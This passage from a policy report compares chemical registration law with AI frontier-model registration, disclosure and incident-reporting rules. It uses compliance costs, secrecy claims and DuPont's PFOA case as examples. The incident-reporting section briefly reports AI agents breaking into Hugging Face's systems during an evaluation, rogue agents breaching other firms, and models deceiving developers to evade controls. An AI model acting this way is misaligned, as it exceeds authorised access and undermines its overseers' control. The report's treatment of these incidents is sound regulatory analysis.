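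"Certainty" about the rules benefits some companies more than others. A firm that has paid for its registrations gains when the rules stay the same, and so does a firm with a poor dossier whose registration ECHA might otherwise have revoked.

### What AI compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates for AI concern the EU's high-risk systems. In 2021, Renda and colleagues at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, estimated for the European Commission that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,400 a year maintaining it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the AI Act, used these figures the same year to warn that a small business with a high-risk product could pay up to €400,000. It estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The CEPS researchers objected that the Center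 had treated an upper bound as the normal case, since many companies already do much of the work.

Both sides relied on forecasts, and the REACH forecast was roughly right about total spending but badly wrong about what companies would spend it on. The estimates also cover all the duties on high-risk systems, while filling in the database entry itself costs very little.

By a rough estimate, a frontier training run of 10^26 operations, which takes 56 million chip-hours, would cost $112 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. If the developer employed 15 people on safety frameworks, reports and filings, at $400,000 each, it would spend $6 million a year on them, or about 5 percent of the cost of that run. That is 1.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.03 percent for one with $20 billion. The smaller company bears a heavier burden relative to its revenue, as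 the small chemical producer did, but the cost of computing is a much higher barrier than the cost of compliance staff.

New York makes large frontier developers pay for the office that oversees them. If the office cost $6 million a year and six developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. If they split it in proportion to revenue and had combined revenue of $60 billion, that developer would pay only $50,000. EPA instead charges for each notice. Since 2024, the fee for a new chemical has been $37,000, with a discount of more than 80 percent for small businesses.

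Each AI developer makes a different general-purpose model, so a newcomer has to pay for its own evaluations but doesn't have to buy data from a rival to enter the market. Firms that build on someone else's general-purpose model are in a better position than newcomers to the chemicals market, because the AI Act requires the model's provider to give them the documentation they need. This duty doesn't apply if the model qualifies for the open-source exemption.

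### China's filing and small providers

China has no revenue threshold, so a start-up that offers its own chatbot to the public needs the same security assessment as Baidu. It must inspect 4,000 items of training data and write 3,000 test questions. At one minute per item and five minutes per question, this takes about 317 hours, or eight working weeks for one person, not counting the time to mark the answers. That is a much heavier burden for a start-up with six employees than for a large company, and the usual wait of two to five months probably hurts the start-up more than the paperwork does.

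Local subsidies offset some of this. A payment of 500,000 yuan would cover the cost of the eight weeks many times over, but only some cities pay, and only after a firm has completed the filing.

The lighter registration also helps small firms, but it covers only applications that call a model someone else has filed. This makes it cheaper for a small firm to become a customer of a large developer than to fine-tune an open model or run its own copy. The procedure still hasn't limited the market to a handful of companies, since providers had completed 988 full filings by the end of June 2026.

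### Whether registration entrenches the leading laboratories

Critics of AI regulation often argue that leading developers want rules because rules keep competitors out. They point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license powerful models. The usual reply is that thresholds exempt newcomers.

In California and New York, a company with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the safety framework, the disclosure statement and the office's fees, however large its models. Established developers therefore bear costs that their challengers don't, whereas TSCA favored existing chemicals over new ones.

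Some chemical companies avoided growing past their threshold, but AI newcomers seem unlikely to do the same because the new cost would be much smaller relative to their sales. For the chemical firm moving from 9 tonnes to 11, the cost was nearly half a year's sales. For an AI company passing $500 million, it might be 1 or 2 percent of sales, too little to justify turning away customers.

The EU's duties depend on compute, so all of them can apply to a start-up with no revenue. The EU's threshold is also ten times lower than the American one. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about $11 million at the same price per chip-hour, and a 15-person compliance team costing $6 million would add more than half to that. A start-up wouldn't need a team that large, and the Code of Practice allows smaller companies to comply in simpler ways, but the critics have a better case in the EU than in the United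 States.

The argument that regulation favors established firms is even stronger where an authority must approve a model before release. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and waits four months for an answer will have spent $80 million, possibly with nothing to sell in the meantime, while an established developer can keep selling its previous model. Reviews as long as EPA's for new chemicals, which average more than 500 days, would put most AI start-ups out of business. A register that accepts a filing at once doesn't have this effect, so evidence that licensing entrenches large companies shouldn't count against registration, and evidence about registration shouldn't be used to judge licensing.

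Customers can favour large suppliers even when the law doesn't. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites cut the number of outside technology vendors they used by about 15 percent after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The vendor market also became more concentrated, to Google's benefit. Something similar could happen if business customers treated a published safety framework as a sign of quality and avoided developers without one. A small developer could respond by publishing a framework voluntarily, at some cost.

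The American thresholds protect competition but sacrifice some safety, because an exempt start-up with a very capable model may have few safety staff and strong pressure to release quickly. REACH has a similar gap below one tonne, but a company selling 900 kilograms of a solvent can do only limited harm because its business is small, whereas low revenue does not limit the harm an AI model can do.

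## What is published and what stays secret

An authority that can't read every file can publish the files for others to read. Competitors, scientists, campaigners and customers all have reasons to look, and the authority doesn't have to pay them. How much they find depends on what companies may keep secret and who decides that.

### What ECHA puts online

ECHA publishes a version of each REACH registration on its website, including the substance's hazard classification, physical properties, toxicity test results, the doses the company considers safe, and advice on safe use.

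A company can ask ECHA to withhold other items, such as the identity of impurities, the tonnage band or the detailed study summaries. It must explain how publication would harm its business, and it pays a fee for each request. ECHA assesses the explanation and can refuse. The company can't keep the test results themselves secret.

REACH normally treats exact tonnages, precise uses and customers' names as confidential, and ECHA doesn't publish chemical safety reports. The public can therefore learn much more about a chemical's hazards than about people's exposure to it. For example, a reader can look up what dose of a solvent damages a rat's liver, but not how many tonnes of the solvent go into oven cleaner.

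Publishing a study summary doesn't end the owner's temporary right to charge rivals that rely on it in their own registrations.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* sets up a common platform for chemical data. Public authorities have full access, including to confidential information, while other users see only the data that the original chemical laws make public. Anyone can still request a withheld document under the EU's general access rules, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) can release confidential REACH data in an emergency.

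### How companies used TSCA's secrecy rules

Congress also meant the American register to inform the public. According to Creager, TSCA required EPA to release the health data in new-chemical notices along with the chemical's identity. But the law required EPA to protect confidential business information, and companies routinely claimed that the identity was confidential, so EPA published the data under generic names. A reader might learn that a "halogenated alkane" had damaged rats' kidneys without knowing which of many compounds it was.

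Companies claimed the chemical's identity as confidential in about 70 percent of notices between 1979 and 1982, and in 92 percent by 1990, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. The group says companies learned over time that unjustified claims had few consequences.

Stephenson reported to Congress in 2005 that about 95 percent of notices contained at least one confidentiality claim. EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them. The withdrawals suggest that some companies made claims they weren't prepared to defend, but they don't show that most claims were baseless, because EPA had picked claims that looked doubtful. EPA had reviewed about 1,500 new-chemical submissions a year since 1979. Even if all 14 challenges had concerned new chemicals, EPA would have questioned claims in only about one submission in a hundred.

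EPA generally couldn't show the confidential data to state regulators either. In one study, Illinois officials saw some of it with the companies' cooperation. They found chemicals that belonged in emergency plans, and companies that had reported information to EPA but not to the state, even though state rules required it.

EPA tried to limit the secrecy before Congress changed the law. EPA's *TSCA Confidential Business Information* describes a 2010 policy of refusing, with few exceptions, to keep a chemical's identity secret in health and safety studies. The agency also began to review more than 16,000 confidential identities.

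### Confidentiality claims since 2016

The 2016 amendments made it harder for companies to keep information secret and gave most secrecy claims an end date. A company must now justify many claims when it submits them (Environmental Defense Fund, 2018). It still needn't justify claims about its manufacturing process, its customers, its exact production volume or the identity of a chemical not yet on the market.

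EPA has 90 days to review every claim to keep secret the identity of a chemical on the market, and at least a quarter of the other secrecy claims that companies must justify. By 1 April 2025, EPA had made final decisions in 10,693 cases, according to its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* ("CBI" is confidential business information). It approved all the claims under review in 61 percent of cases, denied all of them in 28 percent, and approved some and denied others in the remaining 11 percent. So in about two cases in five, a company had asked for some secrecy that it didn't qualify for or failed to justify.

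EPA was slow to start the new system. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, noted that EPA released its first set of decisions three and a half years after the amendments. EPA was also late in assigning the code numbers that let readers connect documents about a chemical whose name is secret.

Most new confidentiality claims last ten years unless EPA approves a company's request for an extension. The first claims reached that limit on 22 June 2026, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reports that EPA expects the expiries to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. In 2005, industry representatives told Stephenson's team that they could accept such a rule if claims lasted at least five years, because trade secrets lose value with age.

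### What outsiders find in public records

One of the clearest cases concerns pesticides, which companies must test far more thoroughly than industrial chemicals. In 2023, two researchers in Sweden, Axel Mie and Christina Rudén, compared the studies of brain development that pesticide makers had sent to American regulators with those in the companies' EU files. Nine of the 35 studies were missing from the EU files. The researchers judged that seven of the nine had affected or could affect how the EU regulated the pesticide. An EU official could not have spotted the omissions by reading a single file. Two academics, rather than an inspectorate, found them by comparing the EU and American records.

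Outsiders can also draw attention to data that nobody has published. The Environmental Defense Fund reported in 1997 that the public had no access to basic toxicity tests for more than 70 percent of the 3,000 top-selling chemicals in the US. According to Creager, EPA and the industry's own association then checked and found gaps for more than 90 percent of high-volume chemicals. EPA responded with a programme in which companies volunteered data on about 2,800 chemicals. They declined to cover another 300, and Creager writes that the programme was never completed.

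Public scrutiny is also uneven, because campaigners look hardest at products people have heard of. An outsider who reads only a company's summary of a study can't tell whether the laboratory invented the results, so publication is a better substitute for desk checks than for laboratory inspections.

The same approach has begun to work for AI. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework because the framework was public. In a copyright case against Meta, the plaintiffs noticed that the company had listed only nine magazine issues, over 17 years, among its training data. The judge said that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Meta made that disclosure in the lawsuit, not in a public register, but the example shows the value of detail, because the plaintiffs would have had nothing to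 question if Meta had listed only "some magazines".

### What the AI laws make public

| Regime | Public | Kept from the public | Who decides what to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | Test results, hazard classification | Safety reports, exact tonnages | ECHA, on the company's request |
| TSCA since 2016 | Notices with confidential parts removed | Confidential parts | EPA, for the claims it reviews |
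| China, generative AI | Service, provider, filing number | Security assessment | The regulator |
| EU, general-purpose models | Summary of training data | Technical documentation | The Act, and the developer within it |
| California and New York | Safety frameworks, transparency reports | Incident reports, redacted passages | The legislature for incident reports, the developer for redactions |

China's public list lets a user confirm that a chatbot has a filing. The list doesn't show how the model scored on the questions it must refuse, so outsiders can't compare two filed services or check whether officials applied the pass mark evenly.

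In the EU, the AI Office can demand a developer's technical documentation, but the public can't. The Commission must publish a list of the models that present systemic risk. Signatories of the Code of Practice publish summaries of their frameworks and safety reports, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Every developer of a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content taken. Small firms can list fewer domains. A large newspaper can probably find out whether a developer used its site, but an illustrator with a personal web page probably can't.

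California lets developers redact their safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's law copies much of California's text, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The law firm Wiley writes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the New York law permits redactions on the same grounds.

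No official has to approve these redactions. The two states have repeated this feature of the old TSCA, under which confidentiality claims multiplied because EPA rarely questioned them. Readers of an AI safety framework are somewhat better off, because they can see that something is missing and usually why. Illinois will also require developers to publish redacted versions of their yearly audits, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

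Under New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, New York's office will also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, without their contact details. But reports of serious incidents and developers' assessments of the risks from using models internally are exempt from the state's public records law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

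From 2028, the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. There are only a few large developers, so readers may guess which one was involved unless the office removes most of the detail. Readers could still use a report without that detail to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but it would be hard to check a particular company's claims against it.

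### Sharing confidential reports among states

New York's office may share incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments with other government bodies. Under the law's text on the New York State Senate website, the office is to consider factors such as the severity of the incident and whether agencies need to coordinate. The reports it shares stay exempt from New York's public records law.

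New York's exemption can't bind another state, so if New York sent a report to a state without a similar exemption, a journalist there might be able to obtain the report under that state's law. According to BillTrack50, Illinois has amended its Freedom of Information Act to exempt specified information, so exchanges between New York and Illinois should be easier.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. This seems sensible because every state faces the same few developers and models. Illinois's experience with TSCA data suggests that a second regulator may notice things the first one missed. More copies also mean more chances of a leak, so a state that receives reports needs security comparable to New York's. EPA similarly required other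 federal agencies to lock up confidential TSCA files and keep them off internet-connected systems.

### Trade secrets, security and personal data

The main reason for keeping information about chemicals confidential is to protect trade secrets. If a company publishes the exact composition of a new coating, a rival may be able to copy it. AI developers make the same argument about their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, called such data "valuable precisely because they are not public".

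The argument for secrecy is weaker for safety results. A rival that learns a model failed a test of deception hasn't learned how to build the model. REACH makes roughly this distinction by publishing toxicity results while letting companies keep impurities secret. AI secrets also probably lose their value sooner than chemical secrets, because developers replace their models often. TSCA's ten-year limit on secrecy would outlast the commercial life of almost any current model, but California and New York set no limit on how long a redaction may last.

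Security matters less for chemical registers, though it does arise. In 1999, Congress restricted online access to the worst-case accident scenarios that chemical plants file with EPA, because the FBI feared that terrorists would use them to choose targets. People can still read them on paper in federal reading rooms. Those scenarios concern particular sites, whereas knowing that a paint solvent harms the liver at a certain dose is of little use to an attacker and helps painters protect themselves.

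Publishing a worrying result about an AI model can help both defenders and attackers. If a developer reports that its model can break into hospital networks, hospitals know to prepare, but criminals also know which model to steal or whose safeguards to defeat. The exact prompts and methods would usually help an attacker more than the conclusion would, so a developer could often publish the conclusion and give the rest only to officials. But in California and New York, a developer can cite public safety to remove the conclusion too, and neither state requires it to send the unredacted framework to an official who could object.

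Personal data is a minor issue for chemicals. It comes up in studies of workers' health, for example, and the EU's chemicals platform limits officials to the personal data they need for their tasks. It is a bigger problem for AI because a training set can contain millions of people's names, photographs and messages. Publishing the whole set would expose this personal data again, which is a good reason to ask for a summary instead. But secrecy can also hide a developer's use of such data. AI researchers made this point to an appeals court in July 2026, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They added that undisclosed data can conceal benchmark contamination, which means the model was trained on the test questions.

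### The free-speech objection

American developers can also object that the state is forcing them to speak. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies, as well as people, publish things.

The leading case concerns AB 2013, a California law separate from SB 53. Since January 2026, it has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* summarizes the company's arguments that the law unlawfully compels speech, discriminates against its viewpoint, destroys its property by exposing trade secrets, and is too vague.

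The outcome depends heavily on which test the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the options:

- Strict scrutiny is the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely succeeds.
- The *Central Hudson* test covers commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
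- The *Zauderer* test applies to commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. They need only a reasonable connection to a substantial state interest and must not be unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case continues. He thought the summaries required by the law were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models, so he applied the *Central Hudson* test. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win.

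xAI asked the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals to reverse that refusal on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so the law remains in force.

The usual reply to xAI is that governments have long required companies to state facts about their products. Courts have upheld requirements for origin labels on meat and a notice about mobile phone radiation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. The reply is strong for AB 2013 because the law requires a developer to disclose facts it already has and doesn't require it to call its product dangerous.

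A disclosure law is harder to defend in court when it requires companies to state a judgement. Courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings for acrylamide, which forms in fried food, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. A state would probably find it easier to defend a duty to publish the results of a rat study than a duty to print "causes cancer" on a label.

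By the same reasoning, New York's list of names and addresses should be safe. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments that California and New York require are more open to legal challenge because they involve opinions about what might happen. In the states' favour, developers report conclusions they reached under their own frameworks. In a 2024 case about social media, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies.

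A broad ruling for xAI could threaten the frontier AI laws in all three states, according to Transformer. A lawyer who filed a brief for California's side told Transformer he expects the state to win. If California loses, making the filings confidential might not solve the problem for states. The Ninth Circuit has already applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online companies assess risks to children, even though they had to give those assessments only to the attorney general.

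## What must be reported after registration

A registration file goes out of date as sales grow, customers find new uses and laboratories publish new studies. Chemical law therefore requires companies to update their files and to report alarming findings as they arrive. The AI laws contain versions of both duties, along with some deadlines for filing again.

### Updating a REACH dossier

REACH requires a company to update its dossier "without undue delay" when something relevant changes, but for thirteen years nothing defined undue delay. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1435* (2020) finally set limits:

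- three months for most changes to the company's identity, the substance's composition, its uses or its tonnage band, with extra time if the company needs new tests
- six months for new knowledge of risks to people or the environment
- twelve months for revising the chemical safety report or the advice on safe use

The six-month period starts when the company learns of the risk or "may reasonably be expected" to have learned of it, so a company can't gain time by leaving a published study unread. If the risk also requires a revised safety report, as a serious one often will, the company may send everything together within twelve months, so the most serious risks can have the longer deadline.

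Before these limits existed, many companies filed a dossier and never updated it. *Registration-dossiers* (Cornu, 2019), a presentation by an ECHA official, reported that companies had never updated 67 percent of all dossiers. That figure overstates the problem, because the last registration deadline had passed only nine months earlier and many dossiers were too new to need changes. More worryingly, companies had never updated 45 percent of the dossiers that were more than four years old. Most of the updates ECHA did receive came after it had asked for them.

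A dossier needs no update if nothing has changed, so inspectors in 2019 looked for companies that were required to update theirs. Of the 166 they found, 30 had sent nothing and 11 had sent only part of the update, so about a quarter had failed to meet the duty in full (Cuypers, *REF-7 project results*, 2020). Among all 813 companies inspected, 376 had a system for keeping their volumes up to date and 319 had one for uses. ECHA's *REF-7 project report on registration duties* (2020) says the results may not represent the whole market.

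Hammon's *Ongoing Dossier Updates Seen As Big REACH For Industry* describes a study for ECHA on why companies don't update their registrations. Some didn't know they had to, some weren't sure who was responsible, and many lacked the staff or money. The confusion over responsibility is understandable in a joint registration, where every member is responsible for keeping the shared data current.

Companies sent ECHA 45,189 updates between 2021 and 2025, according to CIRS Group. That is about 9,000 a year, for a register that already held more than 90,000 dossiers in 2019. Nobody knows how many updates were due, but ECHA evidently thinks companies sent too few. Its June 2026 report on REACH still lists a lack of timely updates among the main problems, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

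REACH registrations have no expiry date. Adding one would give companies a stronger reason to review their old files. JD Supra's *REACHing For Resilience* describes a Commission idea from April 2025 to limit registrations to ten years, but the idea was dropped with the rest of the REACH revision in April 2026.

### Substantial-risk reports under TSCA

EPA relies heavily on section 8(e) of TSCA to find out what an American company learns about a new chemical after sending its notice. Anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical and obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that it presents a substantial risk must immediately inform EPA, unless they know EPA already has the information. Since 2003, EPA has interpreted "immediately" in its guidance to mean within 30 days.

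The duty covers the old chemicals that went onto the inventory untested, and it applies before anyone has been hurt. But it covers only information a company has obtained. The company is also the first to judge whether a risk is substantial, and DuPont's judgement kept information from EPA for almost twenty years.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

PFOA, or C8, is a PFAS chemical that DuPont used from 1951 at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia in connection with Teflon products. The enlarged rat livers were found around 1961, fifteen years before TSCA, and EPA's case concerned what the company learned later. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005), a memo by EPA's head of enforcement with the agency's allegations attached, gives the details.

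In March 1981 the chemical's manufacturer, 3M, told DuPont that researchers had seen eye damage in rat pups, a result that later studies could not reproduce. By May, DuPont had a document on blood tests of eight pregnant employees. One woman had 78 parts per billion of PFOA in her blood, and her baby's umbilical cord blood had 55, so the chemical had passed from mother to fetus. EPA later put the average American's level at about 5 parts per billion. That December, an internal memo relayed a mother's question about whether a baby's liver was easier to damage than an adult's.

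In March 1982 DuPont told EPA that PFOA crosses the placenta in rats. It didn't mention the human results.

DuPont also tested drinking water, and in 1984 it found PFOA in the public supplies of Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, Ohio. Water from two business taps in Lubeck contained 1.9 ppb in 1987, and samples from home taps reached 3.9 ppb in 1991. In June 1991 the company set a drinking water guideline of 1 ppb, a level it expected to have no effect on people exposed around the clock. It had bought Lubeck's old wells by then, but that month it measured 2.4 ppb in a replacement well 2.7 miles from the plant.

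In January 2000, one of DuPont's lawyers wrote to General Electric that the company had considered whether to report the water results and decided it had nothing to report. One reason was that it had told EPA's waste programme in 1990 about C8 in the Lubeck wells. EPA called this misleading, because the 1990 document described past releases and DuPont's purchase of the wells, which gave the impression that the problem was over.

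In 1997, EPA also asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" on PFOA under the plant's hazardous-waste permit, but DuPont's answer left out the 1981 blood results.

EPA finally got those results from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for residents who were suing DuPont. DuPont had to give him the document during the lawsuit in September 2000 but still didn't send it to EPA. Bilott sent it on 6 March 2001.

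### The 2005 settlement

EPA filed complaints in July and December 2004. During the negotiations DuPont sent it 41 boxes of documents, most of which EPA had seen before, but three unreported rat studies from 1997 turned up in them. The final list had eight alleged violations:

- the 1981 blood results (one count)
- the contaminated tap water (one count)
- the incomplete answer of 1997, under hazardous-waste law rather than TSCA (one count)
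- blood tests of people who lived near the plant (two counts)
- the three rat studies, in which the animals inhaled other perfluorinated chemicals (three counts)

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, the largest administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained, and to spend $6.25 million on projects, mostly research into whether its products break down into PFOA. A DuPont spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently and admitted no liability, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

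The theoretical maximum was far higher. For the blood results alone, EPA counted 5,709 days at $25,000 and 1,495 days at $27,500, a total of $183.8 million. Nakayama explains that EPA settled for much less because a judge might have cut that figure to $6.1 million by deciding that the missing data had not directly disrupted EPA's work, or to $16.6 million by counting only the last five years. The tap-water count could have brought no penalty, because EPA had made the rules unclear in the 1990s with a programme that let companies settle old reporting violations. The whole penalty comes to about $1,400 for each of the 7,204 days that the blood results were late.

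Nakayama reports that other companies sent in significantly more information after the first complaint. The effect on DuPont is less clear. In December 2010 it paid $3.3 million to settle another case over failing to report possible health risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Prompt reporting might not have protected the residents right away. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* records that in 2002, DuPont had to offer alternative drinking water only where PFOA exceeded 150 ppb, a level set by a team working under a state order. EPA replaced this with 0.5 ppb in 2006, and a 2017 amendment lowered it to 0.07 ppb. Officials using the 2002 standard would have accepted even the most contaminated tap water in Lubeck. But DuPont's private guideline was 150 times stricter than that standard, and EPA argued that it might have addressed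 PFOA faster if it had received the human data in 1981.

### Critical safety incidents

California and New York require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report "critical safety incidents". California's law, which New York largely copied, lists four kinds:

- death or injury that results when someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
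- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident. In New York, it has 72 hours after it determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe so, according to Morrison Foerster. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The New York report can be short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also report incidents. The Illinois law covers incident reporting too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

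Under California's AI safety law, an event must be reported only if it harms someone, unless it is the kind that involves deception. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards, and its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, called its failure to cover the hack a mistake. That September, Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

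TSCA's substantial-risk standard, if applied to AI, would probably have required a report of the Hugging Face breach, and perhaps of an alarming test result as well. But the standard is vague, and DuPont relied on its own reading of it for years. California's list is less open to interpretation, though it omits events that a regulator would want to know about.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report:

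- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for most other harm

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. GovAI objects that the EU system doesn't require an independent investigation, so officials may have to rely on the developer's own account.

Hardly any figures exist on what developers have filed. As of early December 2026, California had published no count of incident reports. Its emergency services office must issue yearly anonymised summaries from January 2027, a year before New York's office must start. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from other sources, including independent researchers, companies that rogue agents had breached, and AI firms' own announcements.

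*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's case, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. If some of these incidents had gone unnoticed, even a 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because it starts only once the developer knows of an incident. Applying REACH's rule about what a company should have known would give developers a reason to search their records.

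### Renewals and new versions

A large developer must renew its New York disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if there is a material change. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a renewal would not record new models. A developer that released a model every 73 days, as Anthropic does, would release ten between renewals.

Other duties in New York do more to keep officials informed. A large developer must review its safety framework every year and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice must revise a model's safety report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. They must generally revise the reports for their most capable models at least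 every six months.

China's register lists model families rather than versions. Qian names ten releases from 2025 that appear in it only as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. So officials may have tested a model that behaves quite differently from the one people now use under the same filing number. Under REACH, a company that changes a substance's composition must tell ECHA within three months, unless the change requires new tests.

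### Safety data sheets and model documentation

Suppliers in the EU must give professional customers a safety data sheet with every hazardous chemical. Painters and factory workers are unlikely to look up a solvent in ECHA's register, and their employers rely on the sheet instead. The sheet has 16 sections in a fixed order, on topics including hazards, first aid, firefighting, spills, protective equipment, toxicity and disposal. A supplier that learns of a new hazard must revise the sheet without delay and send it to everyone who bought the product in the past 12 months.

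In turn, a customer who discovers a new hazard, or finds that the recommended precautions don't work, must tell the supplier.

The sheets are often poor. CIRS Group reports high rates of non-compliance, and Cornu found that some registrants described uses so vaguely that customers couldn't tell whether their own use was covered.

Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must make documentation available to other firms that build products on it, and keep that documentation up to date. The documentation must help those firms understand what the model can and can't do, and covers details including its intended tasks, permitted uses, architecture, input limits, licence and the origin of its training data. Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise to answer requests for further information within 14 days.

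The required documentation is closer to an instruction manual than to a safety data sheet. It doesn't have to include safety test results or instructions for what a firm should do when the model goes wrong, which would be the equivalent of a data sheet's sections on first aid and spills. The duty to keep the documentation current doesn't expressly require the developer to warn existing customers. However, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can correct a fault for every customer at once, while a solvent maker can't change solvent it has already sold.

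In China, an application that uses a filed model must display the model's name and filing number. Like the REACH registration number on a data sheet, the filing number lets a customer or an official trace a product back to its source. If officials found a fault in a model, they could look for the applications that display its number. But the number doesn't identify which version of the model each application uses, and it gives firms that build on the model no information about its dangers.

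### Risks that emerge after release

The reporting duties differ mainly in whether they apply before any harm has occurred. This difference matters if, for example, a developer finds six weeks after releasing a model that it can give real help to someone making a nerve agent, but nobody is known to have used it that way.

| Duty | What sets it off | Time limit | Applies before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
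| TSCA, section 8(e) | Information that supports a substantial risk | 30 days under EPA's guidance | Yes |
| REACH, dossier | New knowledge of a risk | 6 months, or 12 with a new safety report | Yes |
| REACH, safety data sheet | New information on hazards | Without delay | Yes |
| California and New York, incidents | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 72 hours | Only for some deception by a model |
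| EU, serious incidents | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Generally no |
| EU, safety report under the Code | Reason to doubt the report's conclusions | A reasonable time | Yes |

A chemical company with comparable news would have to report it to EPA, ECHA and its customers. The developer would not have to file an incident report in California or New York, because no incident has happened. The states might learn of the danger from the transparency report on the developer's next model, or from a quarterly summary if the developer had been assessing risks from its own use of the model. The EU's duty to revise the safety report fits the case best, but it binds only companies that signed the Code.

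Who would first learn of such a danger depends on how people access the model. If they use it through the developer's own service, their requests pass through the developer's computers, and the developer can search any logs it keeps for signs of misuse. The developer is then in a similar position to DuPont, which knew about PFOA before anyone else because it was testing its employees' blood and its neighbours' water.

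A developer that publishes a model's weights usually can't see what people do with their copies, so the first to notice a problem will probably be a victim or an outside researcher. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) that adapted its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang argue that such models urgently need independent incident reporting. New York's channel for reports from the public could receive some of these reports, but a hospital whose computers have failed may not know that an AI model was involved, let alone which one.

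## Designs for a register of frontier models

No American law yet requires developers to register frontier models. New York and Illinois will list the companies that make them, but California keeps no list. Proposals for a fuller register go back to 2023. By December 2026, Congress had three bills on frontier AI before it, all of which would go well beyond registration by letting the government block a dangerous model.

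### Two early designs

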